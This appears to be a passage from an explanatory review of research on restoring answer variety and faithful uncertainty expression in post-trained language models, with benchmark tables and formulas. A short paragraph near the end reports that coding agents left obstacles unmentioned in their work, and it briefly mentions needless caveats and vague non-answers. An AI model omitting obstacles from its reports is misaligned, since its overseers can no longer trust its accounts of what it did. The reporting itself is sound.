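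Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model by having it continue poems. They scored variety as one minus the average similarity of the poems' embeddings. The base model scored 45.4%. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% with an ordinary prompt and about 30% with verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling therefore kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety, while the ordinary prompt kept about a quarter.

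People noticed the difference too. In another test, raters compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, simply asking for a list produced nearly all of the improvement. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

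A high automatic score doesn't show that a second batch would add anything new. The score averages over every pair among 30 outputs, which the model writes in six batches of five. If the model wrote the same five poems in every batch, 360 of the 435 pairs would still compare different poems. Such repetition is plausible, since Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o listed outcomes in nearly the same order each time.

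An AI judge rated the basic prompt's output lower in quality, but the drop was smaller for larger models, which also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Having the model think first avoided the drop and improved quality in larger models. On questions with many right answers, such as naming a US state, verbalized sampling covered more of them, and nearly everything the model listed was still correct.

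The extra variety can also make model output more useful as training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 maths problems with each prompt, then fine-tuned smaller models on the problems. The smaller models' average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% with problems from the ordinary prompt, but rose to 34.3% with those from plain lists and 36.1% with those from verbalized sampling.

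### Deciding by a random string

Verbalized sampling is awkward for someone who wants one answer per run, because they or their software must still choose from the list. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, have the model make the choice itself. A short version of their prompt would be:

> Choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. First write a long, random-looking string. Then use the whole string to make your choice.

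Suppose the string is "k7Q". Computers store these characters as the numbers 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. The last digit is 3, so if the digits 0 to 6 mean A and 7 to 9 mean B, the answer is A. Misaki and Akiba found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mostly worked out methods like this without being told how.

The string doesn't have to be perfectly random. Imagine that the model is tossing a coin, with an even total meaning heads, and that each character's number is even 70% of the time. One character would give 70% heads. With $n$ independent characters, the chance of heads is

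$$\tfrac12\bigl(1+0.4^n\bigr),$$

which is already down to 50.5% for five characters. But if the model writes almost the same string every time, or uses only the first character of it, the bias remains.

The table shows the total variation distance between the requested shares and the shares observed over 100 runs, first with an ordinary prompt and then with the random string. Zero would be a perfect match.

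| Model | Fair coin | 30/70 split | Nine options, one favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 → 0.08 | 0.30 → 0.11 | 0.63 → 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.10 → 0.06 | 0.30 → 0.06 | 0.64 → 0.25 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.30 → 0.05 | 0.61 → 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.25 → 0.06 | 0.26 → 0.04 | 0.46 → 0.14 |
| Random-number program | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, came close to the random-number program. A model that always chooses the likelier option on the 30/70 split gets a distance of 0.30, so the prompt fixed almost exactly the failure that Jang and colleagues described. The prompt also let a model compete about evenly at Rock Paper Scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns.

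A random-number program can choose from a fixed set of options, so the string is more useful for open-ended requests, where no program can list the options. For creative requests, DeepSeek-R1 usually made a template and filled in the details using parts of the string. In eight tries at each of NoveltyBench's hand-picked prompts, it gave 6.19 different answers on average, compared with 4.70 when the prompt only asked for a different answer each time.

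Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 was simpler and achieved much of that gain. It increased the number of different answers to 5.57, and the answers' usefulness score was slightly higher than with the string (6.03 against 5.92). Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought*, a summary from the researchers' company, reports that the method beat the alternatives in all six categories of prompt, but the paper's results show ties in two.

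The method suits capable models best. Misaki and Akiba warn that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the arithmetic wrong, and that the prompt could distract a model from questions with a single right answer.

### Whether a prompt can restore what training removed

These results seem to contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who conclude from their study of Olmo 3 that lost variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by changing only how one runs a finished model. But the main change they tested was to make the reasoning models answer without written reasoning. Their experiment is evidence against that repair, but it doesn't rule out asking for several answers at once or having the model write a random string, which they didn't test.

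The studies also measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues compared 16 separate runs, each with one final answer. A model that wrote the same list of five poems in every run would have no variety by their measure but would score well by the measure used for verbalized sampling. The random-string experiments are a more direct challenge because they also compared separate runs with one answer each, and variety still increased.

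A weaker version of the Olmo 3 claim fits all of this evidence. Verbalized sampling did not recover about a third of the Tulu base model's variety. A prompt also helps only the people who know to use it. Everyone else still gets the narrow default, which can be changed only through different training or a change to the product.

### Changing what training rewards

When two answers are equally good, ordinary RLHF at its optimum keeps whatever lead one of them had at the start. GX-Chen and colleagues remove that lead by rescaling the rewards. They take a good answer $z$ that was already common and raise the reward of each rarer good answer $y$ to

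$$r(z)+\lambda\log\frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Suppose a model solves a problem by a familiar method 45% of the time and by an unusual one 5% of the time. If both earn a reward of 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the bonus, which bad answers don't get, raises the unusual method's reward to $1+0.1\times\ln 9\approx1.22$. This exactly cancels the method's lower starting probability, so at the optimum the model uses the two methods equally often.

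GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. But giving every good answer equal probability still favors ideas that can be worded well in more ways. If one plot has 90 good wordings and another has 10, the first plot would appear in 90% of the stories.

Sinha and colleagues instead change training through inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by how often the answer appears. This cancels the advantage common answers have in the feedback loop. On reasoning and molecule-design tasks, models trained this way found a wider range of good answers than models with standard training and performed at least as well.

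In theory, the trained model then gives each answer with a probability proportional to its reward. This works well if bad answers get no reward. But if the model has only two possible answers, a good one and a mediocre one that gets half as much reward, it would give the mediocre one a third of the time. The method also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for a number puzzle and much harder for a story.

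Other methods add a reward for variety to preference training. Misaki and Akiba describe DivPO as training a model to favour answers that are rare but good. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) rewards unfamiliar word choices. A small network predicts the model's internal state after the next word, and the model gets a bonus when the prediction is wrong. The bonus shrinks as the network learns to predict a pattern, and the model never gets one for choosing its most probable word.

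Researchers tested a bonus added to RLHF by training four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The bonus recovered between 8% and 51% of the variety in wording that RLHF had removed after supervised fine-tuning, but only 6% to 19% of the variety in meaning, so it mostly produced new phrasings of similar summaries. The reward model scored these summaries at least as highly as those from ordinary RLHF.

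### Setting a target for opinions

For contested questions, a developer may want to decide how often each view appears. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which adds a second penalty to the RLHF objective:

$$\text{average reward}-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that express each view, $q$ is the developer's target and $\mu$ is the weight of the new penalty. At the optimum, the share of each view $s$ is a compromise between the target and what RLHF alone would produce:

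$$p^*(s)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)}\;q(s)^{\mu/(\lambda+\mu)}.$$

If RLHF alone would give a 98/2 split between two views and the target is 50/50, setting $\mu = \lambda$ gives about 88/12, and setting $\mu = 9\lambda$ gives about 60/40. The penalty doesn't change the mix of answers within each view, so the model could still argue for each view in the same stock way every time.

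In practice, one AI judge identifies the prompts where the target applies, and another rates the view in each answer. Training then compares the combined ratings from all those prompts with the target. A model could therefore meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues suggest that matching the target across prompts may be the more natural goal, since the overall mix of views is what matters in use. In two preliminary tests with a Llama 3 model, the mix moved closer to the target while the model still learned the behaviour the reward favoured. They leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

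### Training on many answers to the same request

Sorensen and colleagues' method, spectrum tuning, trains the base model on varied data from more than 40 sources instead of changing the reward. A training example might describe a survey and then list one person's answers in random order. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and any earlier answers. For the first answer, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers people might plausibly give. As it sees more answers, it learns to adapt to the person.

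The researchers tested three models on tasks from sources they had left out of training. In 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, the spectrum-tuned model gave the real answers a higher probability than its base model did. It chose the right answer about as often as the base model in 10 comparisons, more often in three and less often in two. On the World Values Survey, spectrum tuning raised the average probability Gemma gave to the person's real answer from 22% to 26%, whereas ordinary tuning had sharply reduced it.

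Spectrum tuning restores much of what ordinary tuning takes away, but it can't simply replace it. Sorensen and colleagues trained the models only to match distributions and left out chat data, so the results don't show that a spectrum-tuned model would make a good assistant. Ordinary tuning also did better on one task close to its purpose, predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer. Gemma's ordinary tuned version was right 44.6% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the spectrum-tuned version.

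### Borrowing words from the base model

Another approach keeps the tuned model but uses the base model to generate some of the words. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) describes one such method, BACo, which switches between the two models word by word. It uses the tuned model for punctuation, formatting and words that are easy to predict, and the base model where many words are plausible. This requires running both models at once, and some developers don't release their base models.

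CreativeInstruct, published in August 2026, teaches one model to imitate this switching. Sahu and colleagues used BACo to write 12,000 answers to writing prompts and put markers around the passages that came from the base model. They then trained the tuned model further on these answers. When the resulting model writes a new story, it inserts the markers itself and writes more freely between them.

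The table compares the ordinary tuned models with their CreativeInstruct versions. Variety is the average distance between stories' embeddings. An AI judge scored coherence and relevance from 1 to 5, and a reward model trained on people's preferences about writing scored quality from 1 to 10.

| Model | Variety | Coherence | Relevance | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 → 0.46 | 3.69 → 3.55 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
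| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.29 → 0.40 | 4.18 → 3.82 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.25 → 0.30 | 4.54 → 3.89 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.40 → 0.37 | 3.50 → 3.47 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.25 → 0.30 | 4.45 → 4.36 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

Variety rose in four of the five models, and people found the new stories more creative in 70.3% of comparisons. But coherence and relevance fell in every model, although the paper's abstract describes the gains as coming "without sacrificing quality". The fall in relevance matters most here because a story that drifts from its prompt fails to follow instructions. A rival method, which trains on preferences for creative writing, did worse on this trade-off. In the Llama model, it raised variety only to 0.35, while relevance fell to 3.09.

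The markers themselves seem to help, since all five models were less coherent when trained on the same answers without them. The extra variety also helped outside fiction. Reinforcement learning on maths problems improved Qwen3 8B's scores on two maths tests by about 4 and 5 points more when it started from the CreativeInstruct version. So reducing repetition can also make a model better at tasks that need only one right answer, probably because varied attempts give training more to learn from.

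### Hedges that match the model's doubt

Unlike these methods, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, is designed to put hedges in the right places. The researchers ask a model the same question ten times and compare each answer with the others. If 40% of the others contradict an answer, they set the model's confidence in it at 60% and rewrite it to include "likely". They use "possible" when confidence is below 55% and "certain" when it is above 90%. They then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.

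The researchers tested the result by comparing how sure each answer sounded with how consistently the model gave it. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's consistency. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 with an ordinary prompt and 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. After the training it scored 0.78, and it did nearly as well on two other sets of questions. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions.

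The retrained model can sound odd. When the researchers asked who directed *Two of Us*, the original model named Bruce Beresford without hedging. The retrained model named only Bryan Elsley and said it was "unlikely" to be him. The hedge does at least give the reader a reason to check.

A more serious limit is that the method detects doubt only when a model's answers vary, so repetition can hide doubt. If a narrowed model gives the same wrong answer in all ten runs, the method counts its confidence as 100% and trains it to write "certain".

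Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, correct for this by also using questions with known answers. Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds, adjusts that estimate to fit how often such answers are right, and finds hedges that readers would associate with the new figure. Another model then rewrites the answer with those hedges. If $c$ is the original confidence and $c'$ the adjusted one, the correction is

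$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'}=w\log\frac{c}{1-c}+b,$$

where the system learns $w$ and $b$ from the known answers. With $w=0.5$ and $b=-0.4$, an answer that sounded 90% sure would become one that sounds about 67% sure.

Across five open models and three sets of questions, this improved calibration by at most 58%, and the system needs an extra model call for every answer. As long as $w$ is positive, the correction also can't change which answers sound more confident than others. It can make a model less overconfident in general, but the hedges will separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as the original estimate did.

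### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer could also build calibration into the reward. Suppose the model states a confidence $c$ with each answer and earns

$$y-(c-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability estimate was. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when $c=p$, so the model does best by stating its real confidence. With a 20% chance of being right, an honest model averages 0.04 points, while one that claims certainty averages $0.2-0.8=-0.6$.

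When the model is honest, the average reward is $p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the reward still favours the answer most likely to be right, but it also favours giving that same answer every time. For a factual question, this is usually what the user wants. The reward doesn't help with a model that keeps writing the same story, and a story has no right answer from which to compute $y$.

### Changes in products

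OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules both discourage needless caveats, but rules don't show how often a product still adds them. Fewer refusals wouldn't show that hedging had decreased either, since a model may give a vague answer instead of refusing.

OpenAI does report a measured effect for the opposite problem, missing disclosures. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the number of obstacles that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol left unmentioned. Such instructions are quick to add, but people who use the same models through software without them may not get the benefit.

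It is harder to tell whether developers have fixed repeated answers. GPT-5.4's random numbers varied far more than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, so finished assistants don't all have the fault to the same degree. But the comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI tried to fix it.

### Repairing both faults in one model

None of these studies shows an assistant with both faults fixed. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning deliberately leaves the mix of answers unchanged, so a model that repeats itself will continue to do so. The tests of CreativeInstruct used stories and did not measure hedging.

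The repairs could also interfere with each other. If a model used a random string to choose its answer to a factual question, it would sometimes pick an answer to which it assigned a low probability. Its answers would then contradict each other more often, and training based on those contradictions would add hedges that reflect the random choice rather than the model's uncertainty. A combined repair would need to vary answers only where several are acceptable and hedge only claims that could be wrong.

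Verbalized sampling could let a model give varied answers and express its uncertainty at the same time. For a question about an obscure film, a model could name three possible directors with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. But when Zhang and colleagues tested the method on questions with many right answers, they scored only the answers, so the results don't show whether a reader could trust the stated probabilities.

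Spectrum tuning comes closest to improving both. Sorensen and colleagues report that a model tuned this way often covers more of the possible answers than either the base model or the ordinary tuned version, and that it was the best calibrated of the three in 9 of 15 comparisons. However, this calibration is of the model's internal probabilities, mostly for predicting what people will say, so a well-calibrated model can still write a wrong answer without a hedge.
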